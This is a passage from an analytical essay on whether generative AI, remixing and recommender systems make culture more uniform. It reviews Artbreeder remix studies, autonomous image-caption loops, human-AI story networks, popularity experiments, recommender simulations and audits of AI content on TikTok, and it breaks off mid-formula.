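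A simpler version works for pictures. Suppose each remix has a 20% chance of turning a landscape into a portrait (a) and a 5% chance of turning a portrait into a landscape (b). The share of portraits stops changing when the two flows balance, which happens at

share of portraits = a / (a + b) = 80%

A collection that starts with only landscapes will be about 75% portraits after ten remixes, while one that starts with only portraits will fall towards 80% portraits. Some variety remains once the mix stops changing, and the amount depends on how unequal the biases are.

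Remixing differs from these experiments because users don't have to remember the picture. The software gets an exact copy, so any drift comes from what users ask for and how the model responds. Users also choose which picture to build on, while a student in a chain had to learn from the previous person.

### Artbreeder's remix parties

Since April 2024, Artbreeder has held daily "remix parties". The site posts a seed image, and users remix it or any other entry. They are told to "keep some aspect of the original while adding your own twist". Youngblood and colleagues analysed 130,882 images from 368 parties held up to May 2025. They used half of the parties to train their measure of novelty, which left 65,108 remixes by 780 people to model. About 63% of these remixes combined more than one parent image, and 68% used a text prompt.

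Novelty here means rarity in embedding space. Images at the 10th percentile of novelty are polished, almost interchangeable fantasy portraits of women, while those at the 90th include mock magazine covers, cartoon interiors and photorealistic portraits. A high score therefore mostly means that an image departs from the site's usual style, although a few of the highest-scoring images are broken. A simpler measure, the average distance to the ten nearest training examples, ranked images similarly (a correlation of 0.85).

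The researchers measured complexity by using software to divide each picture into patches of similar pixels, then counting the patches. The count had a correlation of 0.49 with the size of the compressed file but only 0.26 with the number of recognisable objects. It measures visual detail rather than how many things a picture shows.

Their statistical model, a Bayesian multilevel structural equation model, amounts to five separate regressions. Three predict a remix's novelty, its complexity and its distance from its parents. The other two predict how many likes and how many further remixes it gets. With every variable in standard deviations, the main terms for novelty are

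novelty of remix = 0.46 × novelty of parents + 0.25 × novelty of prompt − 0.13 × number of parents − 0.01 × time since the seed + other terms

The prompt term applies only to remixes that used a prompt. The other terms include the complexity of the parents and a separate baseline for each party, user and tool. The researchers treat all the coefficients as associations rather than proven causes.

A picture whose parents are one standard deviation more novel than average is expected to be 0.46 standard deviations more novel, other things equal. After a second remix, 0.46², or about 0.21, would remain. Remixes of an unusual picture therefore lose most of its novelty within a few steps unless someone adds something new, such as an unusual prompt. Remixes that blend more pictures also tend to be more ordinary.

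Blends of two very different pictures were especially novel in the full model, but the effect reversed when the researchers looked only at images with several parents, so they draw no conclusion about it.

### What changed during a party

Remixes stayed closer to the images they were made from as a party went on. The average distance between a remix and its parent image fell from 0.45 at one step from the seed to 0.30 at 13 or more steps. In 85% of parties, this distance was smaller in the last third than in the first. Researchers who study iterated learning take shrinking changes as a sign that a chain is settling down. Novelty rose for the first six to nine hours, then fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, while complexity stayed flat.

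Many lines of remixes could each settle on a different picture, so small steps don't make a collection uniform. The evidence that images within a party became more alike is weaker. Their spread narrowed from the third step onwards in 73% of parties. The researchers also sorted the images into 15 groups and calculated the chance that two randomly drawn images belong to the same group (the Herfindahl index). It rose by only half a percentage point over a party, and the margin of error barely excluded zero.

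The content of the images changed more clearly. The table lists the nine groups whose share of images changed by more than the margin of error.

| Group | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Close-up portraits of women | +3.3 |
| Armoured fantasy figures | +2.6 |
| Women in period gowns | +2.1 |
| Couples dancing or embracing | +1.9 |
| Ornate crowned portraits | +1.4 |
| Insects and aquatic organisms | −0.7 |
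| Small figure in a large scene | −0.9 |
| Flowers and abstract pattern | −3.0 |
| Landscapes and architecture | −5.1 |

The five groups that grew gained about 11 percentage points in total, and in all of them a human figure fills most of the frame. They mostly show young women in fantasy, period or decorative styles, much like the pictures with the lowest novelty scores. The parties were therefore drifting towards what was already the most common kind of picture on the site.

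In a May 2026 preprint, Youngblood and colleagues had made a stronger claim, that images became simpler and converged on "attractors" such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. They had picked these examples by eye from a map of the images. When they later counted, landscapes and architecture had declined the most, and in the published paper they write that they haven't demonstrated attractors in the strict sense. The older claim still appears in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a September review in which Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) describe a drift towards "thematic attractors".

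The direct effect of time is also small. In the model, an extra standard deviation of time goes with a fall in novelty of 0.01 standard deviations. Even if 46% of that loss carries over from each remix to the next, the total is less than 0.02. Most of the raw fall of 0.3 presumably comes from things the model holds constant, such as more ordinary prompts or different people taking part later in the day.

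Each party also starts again from a seed the site supplies, so narrowing in one party doesn't carry over to the next unless users' habits do. The study can't show whether habits changed, because using a separate baseline for each party removes any month-to-month trend. It is good evidence that remixes become less varied within a day or so, but not that Artbreeder's pictures became less varied over the year.

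### Liking a picture and building on it

Users remixed different kinds of pictures from the ones they liked. The next table gives the estimated change in likes and remixes for a picture one standard deviation higher on each measure, with the other measures held constant.

| Measure | Likes | Remixes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +4% | no clear change |
| Complexity | no clear change | −7% |
| Distance from parents | −1% | +3% |

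Youngblood and colleagues see a parallel in hip-hop and electronic musicians, who sample drum breaks most often. These plain rhythms are easy to rework. A very detailed picture may leave a remixer little to add.

The preprint reported that users remixed novel images less, which would have been a stronger reason to expect convergence. That result came from a Poisson model, a standard model for counts, which fitted the data badly. It predicted that 43% of images would get no remixes, but 65% got none, and its margins of error were far too narrow. With a model that allows for many zeros and a few very popular images, the association between novelty and remixing disappeared. Complexity was associated with fewer remixes in every version of the analysis.

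These results complicate the first premise of the loop argument, that people reuse what they see succeed. On Artbreeder, novelty helps a picture get likes but doesn't help it get remixed. A gallery of the most-liked pictures would therefore slightly overstate how novel the site's remixes are. On sites that rank posts by likes, the pictures users see most may not be the ones they would find easiest to build on.

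By a rough calculation, users' choice of which pictures to remix has little effect on later images. If remixes fall by 7% for each standard deviation of complexity, the pictures people build on are about 0.07 standard deviations simpler than the average picture. Remixes inherit about 44% of their parents' complexity, so the next generation is only 0.03 standard deviations simpler. Users can easily put that detail back, which fits the flat trend in complexity. If users instead chose starting pictures in proportion to likes, the next generation would be about 0.02 standard deviations more novel. Neither preference could change a party much, since the median image was only three steps from the seed.

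The study doesn't test whether likes lead to remixes, because its model doesn't include an effect of likes on remixes. A picture with many likes might attract remixers whatever it looks like. To test this, researchers would need to know which pictures each user saw and how many likes those pictures had at the time. The measured features and timing also explain only about 7% of the variation in remixes, compared with 43% for likes.

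Youngblood and colleagues cannot separate human choice from model bias. Artbreeder's tools use Stable Diffusion and FLUX, which may turn all sorts of requests into fantasy portraits, or users may want such portraits. The instruction to keep part of the original would also keep remixes similar to the images they came from, whatever users preferred.

### Loops with no people in them

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran a loop without people to see what the models do alone. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, a second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers used a search program to find 100 starting prompts that differed as much as possible. They ran each prompt for 100 rounds at seven levels of randomness,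 for a total of 700 runs.

One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents for a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room. Other runs drifted just as far. The final descriptions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 to 0.15 to their starting prompts. Most of the change came early, and after about 20 rounds the amount of change per round held steady.

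The final descriptions from all 700 runs fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". More randomness made each step larger but led to much the same subjects. Runs with all 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models also converged on generic images. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in step size, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. That makes sense if most of the loss of detail happens in the description, since the next picture can't include what the description leaves out.

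The figure of 12 groups is approximate. The researchers chose it using a rule of thumb for how many groups summarise a set of data well, and the same rule gave 14 to 20 groups when they analysed each level of randomness separately. Some of the groups are also broad, such as natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting. The count would be easier to interpret alongside the number of groups among the starting prompts.

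The instructions may also have made the images more dramatic. LLaVA had to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which could easily turn an ordinary lighthouse into a stormy one. The 50-word limit probably sped up the drift, but the researchers couldn't check this by allowing longer descriptions, because embeddings of short and long texts aren't comparable. The models are also several years old, and newer ones that describe pictures more fully might drift more slowly.

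In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Hintze blames the training images, saying that their common denominator "is what we take pictures of". The article also describes runs of up to 1,000 rounds, in which a picture that had stayed the same for hundreds of rounds sometimes switched suddenly to another generic subject. Such switches are expected in iterated learning, as in the portrait and landscape example, where the overall mix settles while individual lines of pictures keep switching.

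People on real platforms do something similar when they use software to recover a prompt from a picture and paste in the result. But few would do this 100 times in a row without changing anything.

Drift was much weaker on Artbreeder than in these loops, but people may not be the reason. Artbreeder's tools work from the picture itself rather than a short description of it, and its lines of remixes are far shorter. Either difference could explain the weaker drift on its own.

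### Networks of people and AI

A fairer test gives people and models the same task for the same number of rounds. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) did this with short stories in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*. They set up three five-by-five grids, each starting with the same story about a man named John who thinks he has lost his key until he hears his cat playing with it indoors. In each of 25 rounds, the participant at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. One grid had only people, one had only GPT-4o, and one had both. None of the people knew that AI might have written some of the stories.

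The researchers measured diversity by how little the stories' distinctive words overlapped. The AI-only grid started out the most diverse, but its score fell by 0.034 over the experiment. The mixed grid started about as low as the human-only grid, rose by 0.098 and finished highest. The average scores across all rounds were 0.880 for the AI-only grid, 0.860 for the mixed grid and 0.823 for the human-only grid.

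In this experiment, people's stories were no more varied than GPT-4o's. People kept John, the cat and the keys to the end, so their stories stayed close to the original and to each other. GPT-4o dropped most of the original story and repeatedly returned to its own themes, with words like "dreams" and "celestial". In the mixed grid, GPT-4o added new material while people kept older elements, which seems to have stopped the stories from all becoming alike.

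The 100 people who rated the stories didn't find the more diverse ones better. On average, they gave the AI-only stories 3.6 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.5 for stories written by people and 2.3 for those from the mixed grid, although the mixed grid's ratings improved over time.

There was apparently only one grid of each kind, since 25 positions over 25 rounds makes 625 stories, exactly the number of people in the human condition. A single grid's result could be due to chance, and the reported margins of error don't cover that because they reflect differences between participants. Part of the mixed grid's diversity score may also come from simply combining two sources. If people write about John's keys and GPT-4o writes about the cosmos, a collection with both will score as diverse even if neither influences the other, just as early adopters of a tool can add variety to a population.

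*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a larger experiment of the same kind with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, makes the mechanical explanation less likely to be the whole story. Diversity again fell sharply in AI-only networks and was highest in mixed ones. People in mixed networks also produced substantially more diverse stories than people who interacted only with other people. In *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues report that AI agents also stayed more diverse when they interacted with people. Combining different models, such as GPT and Claude, gave part of the benefit without any people.

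Mixed groups aren't always the most varied, though. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which players guessed a hidden word, learned how close in meaning each guess was and passed their best guess to the next player. People who played a whole game alone were the most varied, with distinct words making up 86% of their guesses, compared with 58% in mixed chains and 37% in chains of only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chains of only people were also more varied than mixed ones.

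The models stuck to words close to the previous player's best guess in 99% of rounds, even when that guess was poor. People tended to try something different in that case. The mixed chains still scored highest on average, at 88 compared with 65 for Gemini alone. Some repetition is a sign of success in this game, because a group close to the answer should keep guessing similar words. A remix party has no right answer, so the story experiments are probably the better guide to what happens there.

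### When people add variety

People were more conservative than the models in the story experiments but less conservative in the guessing game. Yet in both, the AI agents were more varied when they worked with people than when they worked only with each other. The portrait and landscape example shows how this can happen even if people are just as biased as models.

Suppose a model remixing images turns landscapes into portraits 20% of the time and portraits into landscapes 5% of the time, while for people the two rates are swapped. If each image is a remix of the one before, a chain made only by models settles at 80% portraits, and a chain made only by people settles at 20%. In either chain, two randomly chosen images show different subjects 32% of the time. If a person and a model are equally likely to make each remix, landscapes become portraits 12.5% of the time, and portraits become landscapes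 at the same rate. The chain then settles at half portraits and half landscapes, and two randomly chosen images show different subjects 50% of the time.

But if people and models share the same bias, mixing them changes nothing. This may be the case on Artbreeder, where images drifted towards pictures that users probably like and that image models probably make easily. Smith considers it an open question how iterated learning works among learners with different biases, and most models and experiments assume that all learners are alike.

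Models can also add variety that people then keep. The review by Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues describes an experiment that put three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of learners. The agents had found a counterintuitive strategy that only one in 600 people discovered alone, and it spread and survived through four later generations made up entirely of people. People had a reason to copy the strategy because it gave better results. Unusual images on Artbreeder don't have that advantage, and they get more likes but not more remixes.

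Group size may also matter. Larger remix parties produced images that differed more from their parents and were slightly more novel, although the difference in novelty was no longer clear among images with several parents.

Artbreeder could separate human choice from model bias by running some parties with software in place of users. The software would start from the same seeds and pick parent images and prompts at random from past parties. If portraits of women still became more common, the models would be the likely cause. If they became more common only when people took part, the cause would be the images people chose to build on and the prompts they wrote.

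## How popularity and ranking shape what is seen

People can only copy or remix work they have seen, and many sharing sites show popular work first. A few early likes can therefore bring a picture more views, which can bring more likes.

### How an early lead grows

The Pólya urn is the simplest model of this process. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each ball stands for a like, and each colour for one of two equally good pictures, so a picture's chance of getting the next like equals its current share of likes.

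If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. Once the urn holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely, so red is as likely to make up 90% of the balls as 50%.

The share of red balls moves a lot at first and then settles. The first draw takes it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, but once the urn holds 1,000 balls, each new ball changes it by less than 0.1 percentage points. The share doesn't tend to return to 50%, because the expected share after each draw is the same as the share before it. A second run would probably settle at a different mix, even though the pictures are equally good.

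The outcome is more extreme if a popular picture attracts more than its share. Suppose red has a share x of the likes, and its chance of getting the next one is

x² / [x² + (1 − x)²]

If two pictures attract new likes in proportion to the square of the likes they already have, a picture with 60% of the likes gets 69% of new ones, and a picture with 80% gets 94%. The lead keeps growing until one picture has nearly all the likes, and early luck largely decides which. If square roots replace the squares, a picture with 60% of the likes gets only 55% of new ones, and the shares drift back towards equality. The square-root version might describe users who are tired of seeing the same thing.

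On a real site new pictures keep arriving, so few pictures stay on top for long. But the colours could also stand for styles, and a style can keep its lead if people keep making new pictures in it.

### The Music Lab experiment

A real hit happens only once, so it's hard to tell how much of its success was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same music market several times in parallel. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and download it for free.

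The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Because members of the independent group couldn't influence each other, the researchers used that group's download shares as a measure of each song's quality.

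There were two experiments. In the first, each person saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient:

G = average difference in share between two songs / (2 × average share)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight worlds had a higher coefficient than the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, so success was less predictable. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

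This is strong evidence that people respond to visible popularity and that their response makes success partly a matter of luck. The evidence on ranking is weaker. The second experiment changed the order of the songs as well as making the counts more prominent, so some participants may have clicked on whatever was at the top. The participants also differed, with 36% female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. Comparisons within each experiment don't have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to groups.

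Inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, also stayed fairly stable as more people entered each world. This looks more like the basic urn than the version in which one item takes everything. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, partly because their market had so few songs. Someone facing thousands of pictures has more reason to start with the popular ones.

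A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false counts. The researchers inverted the songs' true popularity and let 12,207 participants listen and download. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the inversion as a whole didn't last. Fake likes on a sharing site could presumably give a post a similar start.

### Learning from clicks the system helped cause

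Recommender systems usually learn from what users clicked on or watched before, but users can only click on what they see, and the system chooses much of that. Suppose two videos each get clicks from 10% of the people who are shown them. If the system shows video A 8,000 times and video B 2,000 times, A gets 800 clicks and B gets 200. A system that counted only clicks would rate A four times as popular and show it even more. Dividing each video's clicks by the number of times it was shown would reveal that people like the two equally.

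Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a system repeatedly trains on such data. They created communities of 100 artificial users with fixed tastes and added ten new items every round. In each round, a user picked the item with the highest value of

appeal to the user × (position in the list)^−0.8

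The second factor is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth, which roughly matches how people click on ranked lists. A user would therefore pick the tenth item over the first only if it was more than six times as appealing.

One study tested several kinds of recommender system, including one that ranked items by popularity and one that matched items to users' interests, and measured how much users' choices overlapped compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When a system trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained every round, the overlap rose above the ideal level and stayed there, without making users better off. This happened with every system except one that recommended items at random. The popularity ranking made the whole population most alike. The users who benefited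 least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

The simulation shows that retraining can narrow what people choose even if their tastes never change. But the simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of how much they would enjoy each item, so recommendations could add little to what they knew. Recommendations could help more in a gallery of unfamiliar pictures. Chaney and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that reweighting the data to account for what the system had shown users could make them better off and their choices less alike.

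### Wider for each person, narrower for everyone

A recommender system can introduce each person to new things while making everyone's choices more alike. Suppose ten people each listen to two obscure artists, with no overlap between them, and a music service recommends the same star to all ten. If they all start listening to the star, each person now listens to three artists instead of two. But if everyone plays their artists equally often, the star gets a third of all plays, and the chance that two random plays are of the same artist rises from 5% to about 13%.

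Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed how this can happen. They also used an urn model to study how recommendations concentrate sales. In the model, customers choose between a white product and a black one. Without recommendations, each customer picks white with probability p. The system recommends whichever product has sold more, and the customer follows the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is then

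p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead, or p(1 − r) if black is ahead

In the long run, white's share settles at one of these two values. The table shows three examples.

| White's share without recommendations (p) | Chance of following a recommendation (r) | White's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 93% |
| 55% | 75% | 89% or 14% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% or 40% |

In the first example, recommendations make a popular product slightly more popular. In the second, they turn a nearly even market into a lopsided one, and which product wins depends on chance. In the third, if black happens to sell well early on, the market can end up more even than it would have been, but only because many people buy something they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

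The effect also depends on what the recommender system replaces. Fleder and Hosanagar point out that a recommender can increase diversity if people would otherwise have relied on a best-seller list, which favours popular products even more. A personalized feed might therefore show a gallery's visitors more varied pictures than a page sorted by likes would.

#### Simulations with real purchase and listening data

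*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that, across a wide range of recommender systems, each simulated shopper's purchases became more varied as shoppers relied more on recommendations, while purchases across all shoppers became much less varied. The paper notes that Lee and Hosanagar had already found this pattern outside simulations, in controlled experiments on an online retail platform.

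In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue that the benefit to individuals is temporary. They simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm users. They used eight recommender systems, retrained every month, and varied what share of choices came from recommendations, from none to all.

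The effect of recommendations on how concentrated overall consumption was depended on the system and the market. In the Amazon simulation, one system raised the Gini coefficient for all purchases from 0.71 with no recommendations to 0.95 when people always followed them. With that system, raising the share of recommended choices from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut those of electrical outlets by 86%. The effect was much smaller in the Last.fm simulation, where one system that recommends items similar to a user's past choices made listening more varied overall.

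The simulated users' individual diversity fell over time, however much they followed recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the fall to the feedback loop, but that's doubtful, because it apparently happened even when users ignored the recommendations completely. The users were programmed to choose many of their own items from general favourites and past purchases, which could narrow their choices without any recommender system. Comparing levels of use gives better evidence of the recommendations' effect, and individual diversity was generally higher at the end when users followed more of them.

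#### Experiments on Netflix and other platforms

The largest recent experiment found that better recommendations spread viewing more evenly across titles. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed a test on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made over the next 60 days.

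The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which here is the chance that two random plays are of the same title. It fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, while viewing of the least popular half hardly changed. Viewing hours rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles per person rose by 1.2%, so viewers wanted at least some of the added variety that Netflix recommended.

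In a model by Aridor and colleagues, a recommender system falls back on hits when it lacks data about a user's taste for less popular titles. A better system can learn from less data, so it makes this mistake less often. Moderately popular titles gain most because they have enough viewers for the system to learn from, while obscure titles still have too few.

All the researchers worked at Netflix, but the experiment is large and the result fits Fleder and Hosanagar's point about what the system replaces. Both groups had personalized recommendations, so the experiment measures the effect of improving a recommender system rather than having one. The result may also apply poorly to new posts on a sharing site, because a picture uploaded an hour ago has almost no data, which makes it more like an obscure film than a moderately popular one.

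Results from Spotify go against the pattern in the retail experiments. Aridor and colleagues cite a Spotify experiment as evidence that personalization can spread total consumption across more items, while Barlacchi and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that personalization narrows what each person listens to. These findings can both be true because if a service gives jazz fans only jazz and metal fans only metal, each person hears less variety, but listening across the whole service doesn't become more uniform.

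TikTok may work in a similar way. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research by Baumann and colleagues showing that TikTok's feed increases the share of videos that match a user's interests, often within 200 recommendations. The median user watches about 90 videos a day, so this could happen in just over two days. This narrowing would give people less variety to imitate within their own interests, though different groups of users could still become less alike.

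Narrowing isn't always permanent. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an intervention made the recommender system take in fresh data, which helped correct its wrong estimates of what users liked. Someone whose feed is full of AI-generated cats might see fewer of them by prompting the system to try other content.

### What earns likes

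If a gallery ranks by likes, its visitors will mostly see the kinds of picture that get the most likes. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024), in *Patterns of Creativity*, tried to predict likes on Civitai using about 200,000 images and their prompts. Their model included about 70 topics, whether the image was explicit, and three measures of the prompt's originality, based on rare words, unusual word sequences and unusual combinations of topics. The table lists the features whose coefficients the paper reports, with the predicted difference in likes when a prompt includes each one, other things equal.

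| Feature of the prompt | Extra likes |
|---|---|
| Feminine subjects | 4.4 |
| Angles, perspectives and interaction with the viewer | 3.7 |
| Fantasy elements | 3.3 |
| Flattering adjectives | 3.2 |
| Breasts and chest anatomy | 2.8 |

The researchers conclude that an image's subject and looks mattered more to its popularity than the originality of its prompt. The ten most popular images in their data fit this conclusion, prominently featuring fantasy, attractive women and dynamic compositions. But the paper gives no coefficients for the originality measures, so it doesn't show whether originality helped a little, made no difference or hurt.

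The sizes of the coefficients are also somewhat doubtful. The model reportedly explains 83% of the variation in likes, which is surprisingly high given that it leaves out who posted the picture, how long it had been online and where the site displayed it. The p-values don't match the standard errors either. The coefficient for feminine subjects is about 150 times its standard error, which would imply a p-value far below the reported 0.0026.

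Even if the coefficients are right, they don't measure taste alone. If Civitai shows well-liked pictures to more people, a small preference for fantasy portraits could become a large difference in likes, as when video A got four times as many clicks as video B. To separate taste from exposure, researchers would need to know how many people saw each picture.

*TWIGMA*, an older study of Twitter by Chen and Zou, suggests that people may reward unusual images. They collected about 800,000 AI-generated images posted between January 2021 and March 2023, compared each with its closest matches in a collection of human art, and divided the images into five equal groups by similarity. Among accounts with similar numbers of followers, the least similar group got 19% more likes than the most similar. The difference was 10% when they used a general collection of web images instead.

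The margins of error were under one percentage point, but they came from a Poisson regression, the kind of model that led to far too much certainty in the early analysis of Artbreeder. More importantly, an image can differ from human art and still resemble thousands of other generated images. Many of the well-liked images that stood out from human work were explicit anime-style pictures, a popular type of AI image, so the result doesn't show that users reward novelty within AI art. Over the same period, users posted more detailed human portraits and fewer natural scenes and animals, similar to the drift within Artbreeder's remix parties.

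Likes aren't a perfect guide to what people copy, either, since Artbreeder's more novel pictures got slightly more likes but no more remixes.

### Generated items in search results

Generated work could draw attention away from human work if search engines and feeds ranked it higher. In 2023 Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that neural search models, which compare the meanings of texts, tended to rank passages rewritten by a language model above the human originals. That was an early test of text search, so it doesn't show that today's image galleries or video feeds do the same.

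*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) covers TikTok and Instagram searches for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland during June 2025. The hashtags included political ones such as #trump and broader ones such as #health and #history. Researchers at AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, examined the top 30 results by hand and counted the AI-generated items. According to Italy News' *AI slopaganda*, about 25% of TikTok's results included AI-generated images.

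AI Forensics' *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery* (2025) later gave this figure as 25% of "posts on TikTok", which is much too broad because the top results for a few chosen hashtags aren't a random sample of posts. The figure also can't show whether TikTok's ranking favours AI-generated videos, since a neutral ranking would produce the same result if a quarter of all videos with those hashtags were AI-generated.

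Generated videos can also do well under a neutral ranking because their makers can post so many. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) followed 354 largely automated TikTok accounts for a month. They published over 43,000 posts, mostly made with AI, or about four per account per day. The posts drew 4.5 billion views, an average of roughly 105,000 each, though a few hits could account for most of them.

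Suppose every video has a 1% chance of becoming popular. Someone who posts one a month will probably wait years for a hit, while an account that posts 120 a month has a 70% chance of at least one hit in any given month. Its owner can then make more videos like the successful one. Although the ranking treats every video alike, it helps the owner find out what works.

### What new accounts see

The most quoted figures for new accounts come from Kapwing, the video-editing company cited earlier. According to Net Influencer, Kapwing classed 294 of the first 500 videos in a new TikTok account's feed as AI slop, compared with 104 of 500 in an earlier test of YouTube Shorts. The category included videos with obvious AI visuals as well as low-quality clips and compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices, so some of the footage may not have been AI-generated.

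The usual margin of error for a sample of 500 videos, about four percentage points, assumes that the videos are independent, but the TikTok videos all came from one account. If the tester watched several generated videos to the end early on, the feed might have supplied more. A different account could have seen something else. The two tests also took place at different times, so part of the gap between TikTok and YouTube could reflect the spread of AI video in the meantime. General (2026) was already reporting the YouTube result in January, in *Over 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users are AI slop*.

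The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* describes the result as what TikTok shows before its algorithm learns who the user is. This may be true of the first few videos but probably not of all 500, because TikTok's feed can adapt within 200. An audit of more than 100 automated accounts, which *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* also cites, found that watch time is central to what TikTok recommends. How long Kapwing's tester watched each video could therefore have affected the count.

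A more informative audit would use many new accounts, each following a fixed script. Some would watch every video for the same length of time, some would linger on AI-generated ones, and some would skip those. The first group would show TikTok's starting mix, and the other two would show how quickly a user's behaviour changes it.

Such an audit would also test a common claim about how AI slop spreads. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes a cycle in which users like or share generated posts and the recommender system counts this as demand for more. This is plausible because TikTok's recommender is known to respond to watch time and likes, but the paper does not measure the cycle.

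### From what people see to what they make

Researchers have observed some of these steps in experiments with real users. Visible download counts changed which songs people chose, and changes to a recommender system altered what people watched or bought. The evidence that repeated retraining steadily narrows consumption comes mainly from simulations. The Netflix experiment shows that improvements to a system can broaden consumption instead, at least over two months.

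These experiments and simulations can show that attention became more concentrated, but not that later work became less varied, because none of them let popularity influence what people made. The Music Lab used the same 48 songs throughout, Netflix's viewers don't make its films, and the simulation by Chaney and colleagues added ten new items each round regardless of what had been popular.

Ranking could still greatly affect what people have available to copy. Suppose a gallery holds 1,000 equally appealing pictures and attention falls with position as in Chaney and colleagues' formula, with the tenth picture getting 16% as many views as the first. The top ten pictures then get about 23% of all views. The chance that two random views are of the same picture is about 0.94%, compared with 0.1% if every picture got equal attention. By that measure, visitors see about as much variety as they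 would in a gallery of 106 equally viewed pictures.

If the top-ranked pictures are mostly fantasy portraits, a newcomer looking for ideas will see a much narrower range than the site contains. They could still scroll further down, or decide that the site already has enough fantasy portraits.

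## What creators gain by copying

Someone who posts pictures for fun may decide that a gallery already has enough fantasy portraits, but someone who posts for money or followers has to consider what another one is likely to bring in. Generative models have made variations on a hit much cheaper to produce, while the reward for each still depends on how much attention it gets.

### Many copies or one new idea

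The expected profit from an item is

profit = p × R − c

where c is the cost of making it, p is its chance of becoming a hit and R is what a hit pays. The table uses invented figures.

| Item | Cost | Chance of a hit | Payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New idea | $100 | 2% | $10,000 | $100 |
| Copy made by hand | $80 | 1% | $6,000 | −$20 |
| Copy made with a generator | $2 | 1% | $6,000 | $58 |

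In this example, copying by hand loses money because it takes nearly as much work as making something new and is less likely to succeed. With a generator, a creator could make 50 copies for the $100 that one new idea costs. Together, the copies have an expected profit of $2,900, and if they succeed or fail independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one becomes a hit.

Generators can make new ideas cheaper too, but the cost of a new idea would have to fall to about $7 for it to earn as much per dollar as copying. Much of that cost comes from thinking of the idea and finding out whether anyone likes it, which people who copy a hit don't have to do.

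The example assumes that the fiftieth copy does as well as the first. Suppose instead that all the copies of a hit can earn only $6,000 between them. With n copies, each earns $6,000/n on average, and copying stops paying when

n = 6,000 / c

Crowding eventually removes the profit from copying, at 75 copies if people make them by hand and at 3,000, or 40 times as many, if they use a generator. Generator users who could earn $2 for every $1 they spend on new ideas would switch to new ideas sooner, at 1,500 copies.

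### How competition rewards being different

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that homogenization is unlikely to last in competitive markets, because creators whose work resembles everyone else's have to share an audience. In the simplest version, two creators use the same tool, and each makes one of two kinds of picture. The first kind is worth 3 and the second is worth 2, and if both creators make the same kind, they split its value. If one creator makes the first kind with probability p, the other can expect to earn

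3 × (1 − p/2) from the first kind, or 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2) from the second

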